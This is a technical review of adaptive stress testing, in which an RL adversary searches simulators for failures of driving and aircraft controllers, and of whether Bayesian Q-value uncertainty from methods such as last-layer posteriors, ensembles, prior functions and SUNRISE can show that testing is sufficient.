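# Bayesian Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adversarial Testing: Confidence, Calibration and State Coverage

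## Testing a system with a learned adversary

Adversarial testing is a way to find out how an autonomous system fails before it fails in the real world. Engineers put the system, such as the controller of a driverless car or the collision-avoidance computer of an aircraft, into a simulator and let a second program control its surroundings. That program sets the wind gusts, sensor errors and movements of other traffic in order to cause a crash. If it learns by trial and error which disturbances lead to crashes, it is called an adversary, and the controller it works against is called the system under test. The system under test stays fixed throughout the test, so only the adversary learns.

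If a learned adversary finds no crash, engineers have to decide whether to keep searching, because the search has no natural end. Sidrane (2021), in *Safety Assurance for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, proposed training the adversary with Bayesian deep reinforcement learning, which represents the adversary's estimates as probability distributions instead of single numbers. Engineers would then take a narrow distribution as a sign that they had tested that region of the state space enough. Very little published work studies this combination, though each part has been studied separately.

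The obvious alternative to a learning adversary is to run the simulator many times with random disturbances and count the crashes, but a mature system crashes so rarely that the count may well be zero. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* warns that random testing can also miss the failures of learned controllers entirely, sometimes even when the test uses as much computing as the training did. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) compared random sampling with a guided search on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Random sampling found no near collisions at any computing budget they tried, while the guided search found more as its budget grew.

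An overview of the field by the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals an adversary can have: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Sidrane's proposal builds on a method for finding the most likely failure.

### A pedestrian who learns to cause a collision

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, first presented in 2018, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an empty two-lane road, with a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. The car runs a simple driving model and is the system under test, while the adversary controls the pedestrian. Later studies repeatedly used the same scene.

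In reinforcement learning, the state is the relevant information about the scene at one moment, here the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. The action is what the adversary does next. In the crosswalk scene, it consists of six numbers: two for the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, two for the errors added to the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and two for the errors added to its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity. Calling the adversary the "pedestrian" is therefore shorthand, since it also corrupts the car's sensor readings. After each action, the simulator moves to a new state and the adversary receives a numerical reward. A policy is the adversary's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over a run.

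The rest of this report relies on the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. If the Q-values are correct for every state and action, the best policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Suppose that the pedestrian speeds up slightly, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. The estimate for what it just did should then move towards the temporal-difference target

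$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

In an invented example, the acceleration earns a reward of −0.5, the best action in the new state has an estimated value of −3, and there is no discounting. The target is their sum, −3.5. If the current estimate is −5, it is 1.5 below the target, and training raises it part of the way. The −3 is itself an estimate and may be badly off. Q-learning updates estimates using other estimates, and the reward returned at each step ties them to the simulator.

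Deep Q-learning uses a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a value for each action, because positions and velocities vary continuously and a table of Q-values is practical only when there are few states. Two additions keep the training stable. The program stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, because consecutive moments of one run are too similar to make good training data. It also computes the targets with a target network, an older copy of the Q-network that it updates only occasionally. Without that copy, each change to the weights would also shift the targets the network is learning to match. Ordinary deep Q-learning needs a finite set of actions to take the maximum over, so if an action consists of six continuous numbers, one has to divide their ranges into steps or train a second network to propose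 actions.

A second family of methods, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly without needing to rank actions by Q-value. The deep-learning adversaries in the crosswalk studies were all trained with these methods, which matters for Sidrane's proposal.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Say the network gives the action "step off the kerb now" a value of −20. How far can anyone trust that number?

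Part of the doubt may come from chance in the scene. If the car's brakes gripped a little differently on every run, for reasons outside the adversary's control, the same step would sometimes end in a collision and sometimes in a near miss. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and a million more runs would describe the spread of outcomes better without reducing it. The rest of the doubt is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and does shrink with more runs. The pedestrian may have tried the step only twice from this distance, or never, in which case the network extrapolated the −20 from other situations. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) makes the same distinction, treating aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the environment and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the agent. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) adds that,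 for learned values, epistemic uncertainty falls on average as data accumulate, whereas the spread of the returns themselves by definition does not change. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure epistemic uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning.

Only epistemic uncertainty could help an engineer decide whether to run more tests. A distribution that also included aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in outcomes, would stay wide at a slippery crossing no matter how many times the pedestrian had crossed there.

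Stress testing has an advantage here over most uses of reinforcement learning. In the crosswalk scene, the adversary sets every random element of the simulation, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same run, and almost no aleatoric uncertainty remains. The advantage disappears if the simulator or the system under test makes random draws that the adversary does not set.

### Adaptive stress testing

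Adaptive stress testing, the method Sidrane set out to extend, looks for the most likely way a given system can fail. It dates from 2015, when Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, used it on a prototype of ACAS X, the system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to keep airliners from colliding.

The adversary treats the simulator, including the system under test, as a black box. It needs only three operations: reset the simulation, advance it by one step, and check whether it has ended. Each step returns the probability of what just happened and whether a failure has occurred. These modest requirements suited ACAS X, which the researchers had only as compiled software with a hidden internal state. They could still return to any earlier moment by resetting the simulation and replaying the adversary's choices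 up to that point, so the list of those choices served as the state.

The adversary's actions are the disturbances, meaning anything random in the surroundings. Engineers write a probability model from expert knowledge or fit one to data, and the model assigns each disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ a likelihood $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. In the crosswalk model, the pedestrian will most likely hold course, and sharp swerves are improbable.

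The aim is then a constrained maximisation. Among all sequences of disturbances that end in the set of failure states $E$, find the one with the greatest probability:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

The likelihood of a failure matters because failures are easy to find if any sequence of events is allowed. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no controller can do much about it. Failures that could plausibly happen are more useful to a designer. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that finding the most likely failure also gives an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies only to individual failures, so a thousand different failures, each slightly less likely than the most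 likely one, could still add up to a serious risk.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the objective above is a product with a condition attached. The reward function of 2015 bridges the gap:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure occurs} \\ -\infty & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a run that ends in failure is the logarithm of that run's probability. A run that ends without failure scores lower than any run that ends in one. Three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give a total of −3.69, and three with probability 0.3 each give −3.61, so if both sequences end in a crash, the second scores slightly higher. The total equals the log probability only when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. Koren and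 Alsaif's group trained their deep learner with a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies a reward fifty steps ahead by about 0.6 and slightly biases the search towards crashes whose improbable moments come late.

The infinite penalty makes learning nearly impossible if it is applied literally. A pedestrian who misses the bumper by ten centimetres scores the same as one who never leaves the kerb, so the adversary searches at random until the first crash. Lee's group therefore replaced it with a finite penalty that grows with the miss distance, the gap between the two aircraft at their closest point. In the crosswalk version, the penalty for a run without a collision is 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The distance term is optional, and anyone who uses it has to design a suitable one for each new problem.

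The crosswalk reward also replaces the log-likelihood with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between an action and the average one. One jolt at distance 2 incurs a penalty of 1.10, while two milder jolts at distance 1 incur a total of 1.39, so the reward favors the single jolt. But the single jolt is less likely under the Gaussian pedestrian model that the same study assumes. Published results that report a "most likely failure" often use a similar measure of likelihood.

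### The crosswalk results of 2018

Lee's group had used Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that grows a tree of possible action sequences. It runs most of its simulations on branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. In the crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues compared this method with a deep policy-gradient learner from three starting positions: one pedestrian two metres from the centre of the car's lane, one pedestrian four metres from it, and two pedestrians on opposite sides. Both methods found collisions in all three. Rewards closer to zero mean more likely collisions.

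| Scene | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learner | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The deep learner found a more likely collision than tree search each time. This is partly because tree search could not reduce the sensor noise to zero, and small amounts of noise add up over a long run. Without this noise, tree search's scores improve to −71, −15 and −104, but they are still worse than the deep learner's.

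The study reports that the deep learner needed less than one per cent of the computation tree search did. This is true of the first and third scenes, but in the second the figure is 43 per cent. The tree-search figures are also the average of a hundred runs multiplied by a hundred, to represent the effort needed to have confidence in the result, while the deep learner's figures are not multiplied. In the second scene, a single run of tree search took about 18,500 steps on average to reach its first collision, whereas the deep learner took 800,000 to converge. The comparison therefore favours deep learning on the quality of what it finds, but on computation only where collisions are hard to reach.

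The definition of failure also mattered, because the reward function did not distinguish collisions caused by the pedestrian from those caused by a defect in the driving model. In the first and third scenes, the pedestrian caused the collision by walking into a car that could hardly have avoided it. In the second, the adversary exposed a real defect in the driving model, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

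### Why finding nothing is ambiguous

The type of tree search that Lee's group used is guaranteed to converge on the best solution as the number of simulations goes to infinity, though this guarantee is of little use after two thousand simulations. Deep learning has no such guarantee. Training changes the network's weights in small steps toward higher reward, and it can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer list this "local convergence" among the method's known weaknesses.

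The reward can make failures harder to find. If a system fails only under unlikely disturbances, every step towards a failure lowers the reward, while the steps that carry no penalty lead to an uneventful crossing. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tested this effect in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They moved the pedestrian further back, so that holding course no longer caused a collision, and removed the distance term from the reward. In 100 iterations the deep learner found no collision, although tree search and Go-Explore both showed that the scene contained some. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has already reached and resumes searching from them. When Koren and Kochenderfer halved the time step, which doubled the number of decisions per run, only Go-Explore still found collisions. Because the experiment changed the starting position and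 the reward together, it does not isolate the effect of removing the distance term.

In the easy scene, holding course leads to a collision, so the best possible reward is 0. The deep learner, guided by the distance term, beat the other two methods but ended well short of 0. A second round of training started from the last moments of the collision it had found and worked backwards. This brought the score very close to 0, which means the first round had missed a likelier collision.

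Adversaries also miss collisions under easier conditions. In an earlier study, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) varied the starting positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and compared adversaries at 32 starting points, all with the distance term. Tree search found collisions at 21 points. Two deep learners trained from scratch at each point found them at 29 and 30. A third, trained once across the whole range of starts, found them at 25, so it missed at least five points where another adversary had found a collision. The third learner did find a collision near each of the 32 points when it was allowed to start from other places nearby. The most likely collision overall was not at any of the 32 points.

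An engineer with only one adversary sees none of this. In the 2015 aircraft study, the search found a near collision (two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) in 18 per cent of the two-aircraft encounters it examined. Lee and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the other 82 per cent, but the output does not show whether the search had used too few samples or no near collision was reachable from that start.

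Random testing is inefficient, but it can put a statistical bound on the failure probability. If 3,000 independent runs drawn from the disturbance model produce no failure, the failure probability under that model is below about one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. An adversary's runs don't support such a simple bound, because the adversary chooses the disturbances itself and bases each choice on the earlier ones. The survey *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* acknowledges that confidence in a system grows with further samples when no failure appears, but that proving the absence of failures could take a prohibitive number of samples, possibly an infinite one. An engineer therefore needs a criterion for when to stop testing.

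### Sidrane's proposal

In early 2021, Chelsea Sidrane, a doctoral student in the Stanford research group that did much of this work, published a two-page thesis plan at the AAAI conference. Its third research question is how to know that a system has been tested enough when using adaptive stress testing.

Sidrane argues that deep learning makes adaptive stress testing fast and flexible but cannot guarantee finding the best adversarial policy or the corresponding worst-case scenario. It would therefore be useful to know which parts of the original system's state space have been tested enough. As a first step, she trains the adversary with deep, Bayesian, value-based reinforcement learning, citing SUNRISE, a method built on an ensemble of Q-networks. The Bayesian treatment lets her assess the confidence of the adversarial policy. High confidence in a part of the state space "should imply that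 enough samples have been taken" there. She reports that work is under way to assess how reliable these confidence estimates are.

The claim is a conjecture, and its author presented it as one. It applies to individual regions of the state space. If it holds, an engineer could call the pedestrian's approach from the left well tested while the approach from the right still needed work. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "enough" means.

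The term "value-based" matters because the deep adversary in the crosswalk study already used a different kind of distribution. It drew each action from a normal distribution over accelerations and sensor errors, which describes how much the adversary varies its behaviour. The width of that distribution did not depend on the state, so it was the same at a spot the pedestrian had crossed ten thousand times as at one it had never visited. A distribution over Q-values describes uncertainty about how well an action will turn out, which should shrink in states the adversary has visited and stay large in states it has not.

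Sidrane had worked with confidence estimates before in HG-DAgger, a method she developed with colleagues for teaching a car to drive by imitating a human expert. The expert takes over whenever the situation looks unsafe, and the learned policy's average confidence at those moments becomes the threshold below which the car's situation counts as unsafe. The threshold therefore depends on human judgement. An adversary in a simulator has no human expert to provide a threshold this way, and the proposal does not include another way to set one.

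The 2021 plan included a paper on test coverage for adaptive stress testing, and it listed a method for assessing that coverage among the expected contributions of the thesis. The thesis was published as Sidrane (2022), *Neural network verification for nonlinear systems*. Its abstract lists a way of enclosing nonlinear functions between piecewise linear bounds, two applications of it to proving properties of neural networks, and three software packages. These contributions are all in formal verification, one of the plan's three research directions, and the abstract mentions neither adaptive stress testing nor test coverage. There is no known later paper or thesis chapter with results from the 2021 proposal. Any evidence on the proposal's central inference therefore has to come from Bayesian deep reinforcement learning in general, and from stress tests whose adversaries had no measure of their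 own uncertainty.

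## How a Q-network can carry a distribution over values

Bayesian methods measure confidence in a Q-value by putting a probability distribution over the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Each setting of the weights gives its own Q-values, so a distribution over weights produces a distribution over Q-values. Sidrane proposes using the width of the Q-value distribution as the measure of confidence.

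Bayes' rule supplies the distribution. With $\theta$ for the weights and $D$ for the transitions in the replay buffer,

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is how plausible a setting of the weights is before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data given that setting. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled to total one over all settings.

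Researchers usually choose a normal (Gaussian) distribution for both. Under the prior, each weight has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Under the likelihood, the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a Q-value and its target $y$, has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_\epsilon^2}\sum_i \big(Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

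The first term is the squared error that deep Q-learning already minimises. The second is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. So ordinary training with weight decay searches for the peak of this posterior. The Bayesian methods also try to keep the other weight settings that fit the data nearly as well.

*Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Vaart's 2026 doctoral dissertation from Delft, describes three obstacles. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. The targets are themselves uncertain, as the next section discusses. The definition of a reinforcement learning problem also doesn't guarantee that temporal-difference errors are normally distributed or show which prior over the weights is sensible. The Gaussian forms are mostly a convenience. The deterministic crosswalk simulator has no noise to measure, so $\sigma_\epsilon$ instead represents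 how far the targets may be off, and someone has to choose its value.

### A Bayesian last layer

The calculation becomes exact if only the last layer of the network is uncertain and the targets count as given. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, built a method on this. In a standard Q-network the earlier layers turn the state into a list of features $\phi(s)$, 512 of them in their version, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the features for each action:

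$$Q(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top w_a.$$

Once the features are fixed, finding $w_a$ is linear regression, and Bayesian linear regression has a closed solution. Take every transition in which the agent chose action $a$. Put their features side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Phi_a$, and their targets in a list $\mathbf{y}_a$. The posterior of $w_a$ is then a normal distribution with covariance and mean

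$$\mathrm{Cov}_a = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\Phi_a\Phi_a^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar{w}_a = \frac{1}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_a\,\Phi_a\,\mathbf{y}_a .$$

The Q-value is a weighted sum of normal quantities, so it is also normal, with mean $\phi(s)^\top \bar{w}_a$ and variance $\phi(s)^\top \mathrm{Cov}_a\, \phi(s)$. Every new transition adds to $\Phi_a\Phi_a^\top$, which shrinks the covariance because this term is inside the inverse. The term $I/\sigma^2$ comes from the prior and is the only one left when there are no data. The targets appear only in the mean, so with the features fixed, the outcome of a run changes the Q-value's mean but not its variance.

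In an invented example, a single feature equals 1 in every state, $\sigma = 10$ and $\sigma_\epsilon = 2$. Before any data, the value has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. After four transitions with targets −18, −22, −19 and −21, the mean is −19.8 and the variance is $1/(4/4 + 1/100) = 0.99$, so the standard deviation is about 1. After four hundred such transitions, the standard deviation is 0.1.

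In stress testing, a prior centred on zero encourages the adversary to try new actions. No reward in the crosswalk scene is above zero, so the estimated value of an untried action starts at the best total the adversary can reach. But the prior also puts half its probability on values above zero, which the reward function cannot produce.

The agent chooses actions by Thompson sampling. At intervals it draws one set of last-layer weights from the posterior and acts as if they were correct. An action with an uncertain value sometimes gets a high draw, so the agent tries it, and the new data narrow the distribution over its value. The earlier layers train by gradient descent as usual. The Bayesian last layer adds little computation, since the program only occasionally inverts a 512 × 512 matrix, which takes less than a second.

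On fifteen Atari games, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar report a median score improvement of 300 per cent over double deep Q-learning, the ordinary method they modified. Those scores reflect how well the agent explored, and an agent can explore well even if its variance is the wrong size. It is also somewhat unclear which variance the Atari agents had. Schwartz (2025), in *Uncertainty Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the original implementation uses $\sigma$ and $\sigma_\epsilon$ where the printed formula uses their squares, and that it then multiplies the covariance by $\sigma$.

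The posterior also excludes uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers have merged two situations that should be separate, the last layer uses data from one as data about the other, and the variance does not reflect the mistake.

### The forgetting factor

The features keep changing while the network trains, so sums computed from old features go out of date. The implementation deals with this by fading old data out. At each posterior update it takes a fresh batch of transitions with features $\Phi_t$ and replaces the running sum $S$ with

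$$S_t = (1-\alpha)\,S_{t-1} + \Phi_t\Phi_t^\top,$$

and it treats $\Phi_a \mathbf{y}_a$ the same way. The forgetting factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A batch from $k$ updates ago still counts with weight $(1-\alpha)^k$, and these weights add up to $1/\alpha$.

The width is therefore an unreliable measure of the amount of testing. With batches of 2,000, the sum levels off at the equivalent of 200,000 transitions when $\alpha = 0.01$ and about 2,200 when $\alpha = 0.9$. Where the data and not the prior determine the width, the standard deviation on the same runs is about nine and a half times as large with $\alpha = 0.9$ as with $\alpha = 0.01$. With either setting, the standard deviation eventually stops shrinking, however long the test continues.

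In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Schwartz measured the effects of such settings. The thesis varies six settings one at a time, with three values for each and five random seeds per value, and compares the Bayesian deep Q-network with ordinary deep Q-learning. The ordinary agent explores by the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$.

The experiments used three kinds of task. In the MNIST task, the agent receives an image of a handwritten digit, guesses the digit, and immediately gets a reward of +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Deep Sea is a grid of $N \times N$ squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and the only positive reward, +1, comes from moving right $N$ times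 in a row. Random moves succeed with probability $2^{-N}$, about one in a million for $N = 20$. Deep Sea resembles the hard version of the crosswalk scene, which has no distance term.

| Task | Best $\alpha$ | Bayesian deep Q-network | $\epsilon$-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 50.2% correct | 52.3% correct (mean of the five best agents) |
| Cart Pole | 0.01 | no significant difference on average | no significant difference on average |
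| Deep Sea, 10 × 10 | 0.01 | solved, best runs over 10% higher in score | solved |
| Deep Sea, 20 × 20 | 0.9 | reward reached 16.4 times per run | reward never reached |

The forgetting factor mattered most. In the MNIST task the posterior narrowed clearly only at $\alpha = 0.01$. At 0.5 and 0.9 it stayed wide, and about 51 per cent of all steps were exploratory, meaning that the best action under the sampled weights differed from the best action under the mean weights. (The thesis gives the largest value as 0.9 in the text but 1.0 in the list of settings.) Batches of 5,000 reduced the exploratory share to 7.7 per cent. More frequent posterior updates also narrowed the posterior somewhat, although they add no new experience. They only add stored transitions to the sum more often, and a transition added twice has the same effect as two separate transitions.

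The prior's standard deviation $\sigma$ had no consistent effect on posterior width in Cart Pole or the smaller Deep Sea, though the formula might suggest one. A likely reason is that the data term already far outweighed the prior. As expected, higher values of the noise setting $\sigma_\epsilon$ gave wider posteriors.

On the larger Deep Sea grid, the agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ had a much narrower posterior than the agent with $\alpha = 0.9$, and it hardly ever found the reward, the only event worth finding. Raising $\sigma_\epsilon$ to 1.2 brought the average up to one success per run of a million steps, or 50,000 attempts. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, around half of the steps were exploratory and the agent found the reward more often than at any other setting, but the learned Q-values still did not settle at the correct ones. An engineer who took a narrow posterior as a sign of enough testing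 would have preferred the agent with $\alpha = 0.01$, even though it rarely found the reward.

This study is small, with five seeds and three values per setting, and most of the tuning effort went into the Bayesian agent. But the direction of the $\alpha$ effect follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the experiment alone.

### Ensembles and the bootstrap

Ensembles measure uncertainty without a formula for the posterior. The engineer trains several Q-networks on the same problem and measures how much they disagree. If five networks value a step at −18, −19, −20, −21 and −22, the mean is −20 and the standard deviation is 1.4. If their values ranged from −5 to −60 with the same mean, that mean would deserve little trust.

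Disagreement among the networks is informative only if their differences are connected to the data. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) bases these differences on the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique for judging how far to trust an estimate. A statistician draws many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate on each. If the estimates barely change, the data determine the quantity precisely.

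Their version gives one network ten output heads, each with its own Q-values. For each episode (one run from start to finish), the program draws a mask of 0 or 1 for each head and stores it in the replay buffer with the data. A head trains only on transitions for which its mask is 1. The heads start from different random weights, and each has its own target network, so it learns from its own estimates of later values. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it to the end. This is a rough form of Thompson sampling, with ten possible draws instead of a continuous distribution. Because the heads share most of the network, the method ran less than 20 per cent slower than ordinary deep Q-learning.

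The agents performed about equally well whatever the probability $p$ that the mask gave a head a particular piece of data. This held even at $p = 1$, where every head trains on all the data and there is no bootstrap. Osband and colleagues called this strange and used $p = 1$ for their Atari experiments because it took less computation. They suggested that small initial differences between the heads grow because each head keeps refitting to its own targets. The disagreement in the best-known "bootstrapped" agent therefore comes mainly from the random starting weights. Osband and colleagues warned that relying on these weights would not work in all situations and that a more rigorous form of prior might be necessary.

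### Prior functions

Two years later, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the situation in which it fails. If every reward so far has been zero, every resampled data set contains only zero rewards, and all the heads may agree in predicting zero everywhere, even in states that no run has reached. Much the same can happen to an adversary trained only on crossings without collisions. Whichever crossings the masks select, the networks can all learn to predict that no collision is possible.

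Their remedy is to give each member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never train. The member's Q-value is the sum of the two:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_{\theta_k}(s,a) + p_k(s,a).$$

Training adjusts $f_{\theta_k}$ until the sum matches the targets, so the trained part cancels the random part where there are data, and the members agree. Training does not force this cancellation where there are no data, so the members' different random parts make them disagree. One member or another will then overestimate an unvisited state's value enough to lead the agent there.

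On a grid almost identical to Deep Sea, with sizes up to 60 × 60 and 20 members per ensemble, only the ensembles with prior functions learned to solve large grids. Their learning time grew roughly with the cube of the grid size. Pulling each member's weights towards its own random starting point, which seems the more obvious way to add a prior, helped very little. In a version of Cart Pole where the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up, only the ensembles with prior functions ever earned a positive reward, of the methods tested.

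How much the ensemble members disagree in an unvisited state depends on the scale the designer chose for the random networks. A standard deviation of 5 in an unexplored corner of the crosswalk scene therefore reflects both the data and that choice. It can be compared with standard deviations in other states from the same ensemble, but it is not an absolute measure of uncertainty in units of reward.

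### How far an ensemble is Bayesian

For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, Osband and colleagues prove that the construction produces an exact sample from the posterior. The procedure draws one set of weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and fixes it as the prior function. It then adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$ to every target and fits a second linear function so that the sum of the two functions matches the noisy targets. The fit includes a penalty of $\sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$ times the second function's squared weights, and the resulting sum is the posterior sample. An ensemble of such fits has the spread of the posterior, up to sampling error.

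The single-feature example shows why both sources of randomness are necessary. With $n$ transitions and noisy targets $\tilde y_i$, the fitted value works out as

$$\frac{\sum_i \tilde y_i/\sigma_\epsilon^2 + \tilde\theta/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma_\epsilon^2 + 1/\sigma^2}.$$

The noise in the targets contributes $n/\sigma_\epsilon^2$ to the variance of the numerator, and the prior draw contributes $1/\sigma^2$. Dividing their sum by the square of the denominator gives the posterior variance from before, $1/(n/\sigma_\epsilon^2 + 1/\sigma^2)$. Without the target noise, the variance of the numerator would be only $1/\sigma^2$. In the example with four transitions, the standard deviation across the ensemble would then be 0.1, compared with 1 for the posterior.

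Working ensembles often leave out the noise on the targets. In van der Vaart's comparison agents, every member trained on all the data, without this noise. Masks can replace the noise, and the 2018 experiments used them with $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 1$ the masks exclude no data and nothing replaces it. Leaving out the noise is partly harmless in a deterministic simulator, but the targets can still be wrong.

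The proof no longer applies to neural networks, and Osband and colleagues present the linear case only as a sanity check. They say they don't mind whether the effect of a prior function is "philosophically 'Bayesian'". Van der Vaart is stricter and says that prior functions lack a theoretical justification as priors for a neural network. Ensembles also depart from Bayes' rule, which weights each setting of the network's parameters by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. An ensemble weights its members equally, and training pushes each one towards its own best fit instead of sampling from the whole range of good fits.

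The spread of an ensemble with prior functions behaves roughly like that of a posterior, starting wide and narrowing as data accumulate. But its exact width has a Bayesian justification only under assumptions that a deep Q-network doesn't meet.

### SUNRISE

SUNRISE, the method Sidrane cited for the adversary, is an ensemble without prior functions. Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021; not the Lee of the aircraft studies) train five complete agents that share a replay buffer but no weights. They draw masks as bootstrapped DQN does, and they too found that giving every agent all the data usually worked best. In that case, the agents start out differing only in their weights.

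The method uses the disagreement in two places. The first is training, where SUNRISE gives less weight to transitions that lead to states on which the ensemble disagrees. In the version for deep Q-learning, agent $i$ minimises

$$w(s')\Big(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q_i(s',a')\Big)^2, \qquad w(s') = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\bar Q_{\text{std}}(s')\,T\big) + 0.5 .$$

Here $\bar Q_i$ is the agent's target network, and $\bar Q_{\text{std}}(s')$ is the standard deviation, across the five target networks, of the best action's value in the next state. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 at zero. If the networks fully agree, the weight is therefore 1, and strong disagreement lowers it towards 0.5. With the temperature $T$ at 10, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.77, and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 0.51.

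This formula is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If networks are trained on the crosswalk scene's penalties of more than 10,000, their estimates will easily differ by several units. Nearly every weight would then be 0.5, and the weighting would have no effect. Applying SUNRISE to that scene would require rescaling the rewards or choosing a far smaller $T$ than the 10 to 100 that Lee, Laskin and colleagues tried.

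The second place is the choice of action. The agent takes the action that maximises

$$Q_{\text{mean}}(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_{\text{std}}(s,a),$$

the mean over the five networks plus a bonus for disagreement. In an invented case with $\lambda = 1$, waiting at the kerb has a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 1, and stepping out has a mean of −25 and a standard deviation of 7. Stepping out wins, by −18 to −19, because the adversary knows less about it. When training is over the bonus goes, and the agent acts on the means. For continuous actions, such as the pedestrian adversary's, each agent's own policy proposes one action and the formula picks among the five proposals.

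SUNRISE beat the method it extends in 23 of 26 Atari games at 100,000 steps of play. In a separate benchmark it also improved on its base method for all five simulated robots, although the gain on one was tiny. A control experiment on a simulated humanoid, with heavy noise added to the rewards, is more informative about the uncertainty itself. Weights based on disagreement worked better there than random weights from the same range, so the disagreement must carry some information about which targets are unreliable. This doesn't show that the size of the disagreement is right, and $T$, $\lambda$ and the masking probability were chosen because they earned the most reward. The paper's remark that ensembles give "well-calibrated" uncertainty refers to fitting a curve to twenty points and to earlier work outside reinforcement learning.

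The paper uses five agents because performance stopped improving at around that number, but five Q-values give only a rough estimate of a distribution's spread. Even if they were independent draws from a normal posterior, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured figure. A region of the crosswalk could look well tested because the five networks happened to give similar Q-values.

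### Dropout, Laplace and Langevin sampling

Other methods try to get a posterior from a single network. Dropout, which needs the least computation, switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass. It was originally meant to prevent overfitting, but the spread of the outputs over many random selections can serve as the posterior. The only extra computation is running the network several times. However, the rate at which units are switched off doesn't depend on the data. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the entire data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average, which duplicates don't alter. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived, but a spread that is the same after one observation as after a thousand identical ones is a poor basis for deciding when to stop testing. Later versions tune the rate from the data,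 which reduces the problem but without any guarantee of how fast. When Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar tried dropout in their Atari setting, the agent did no better than random play.

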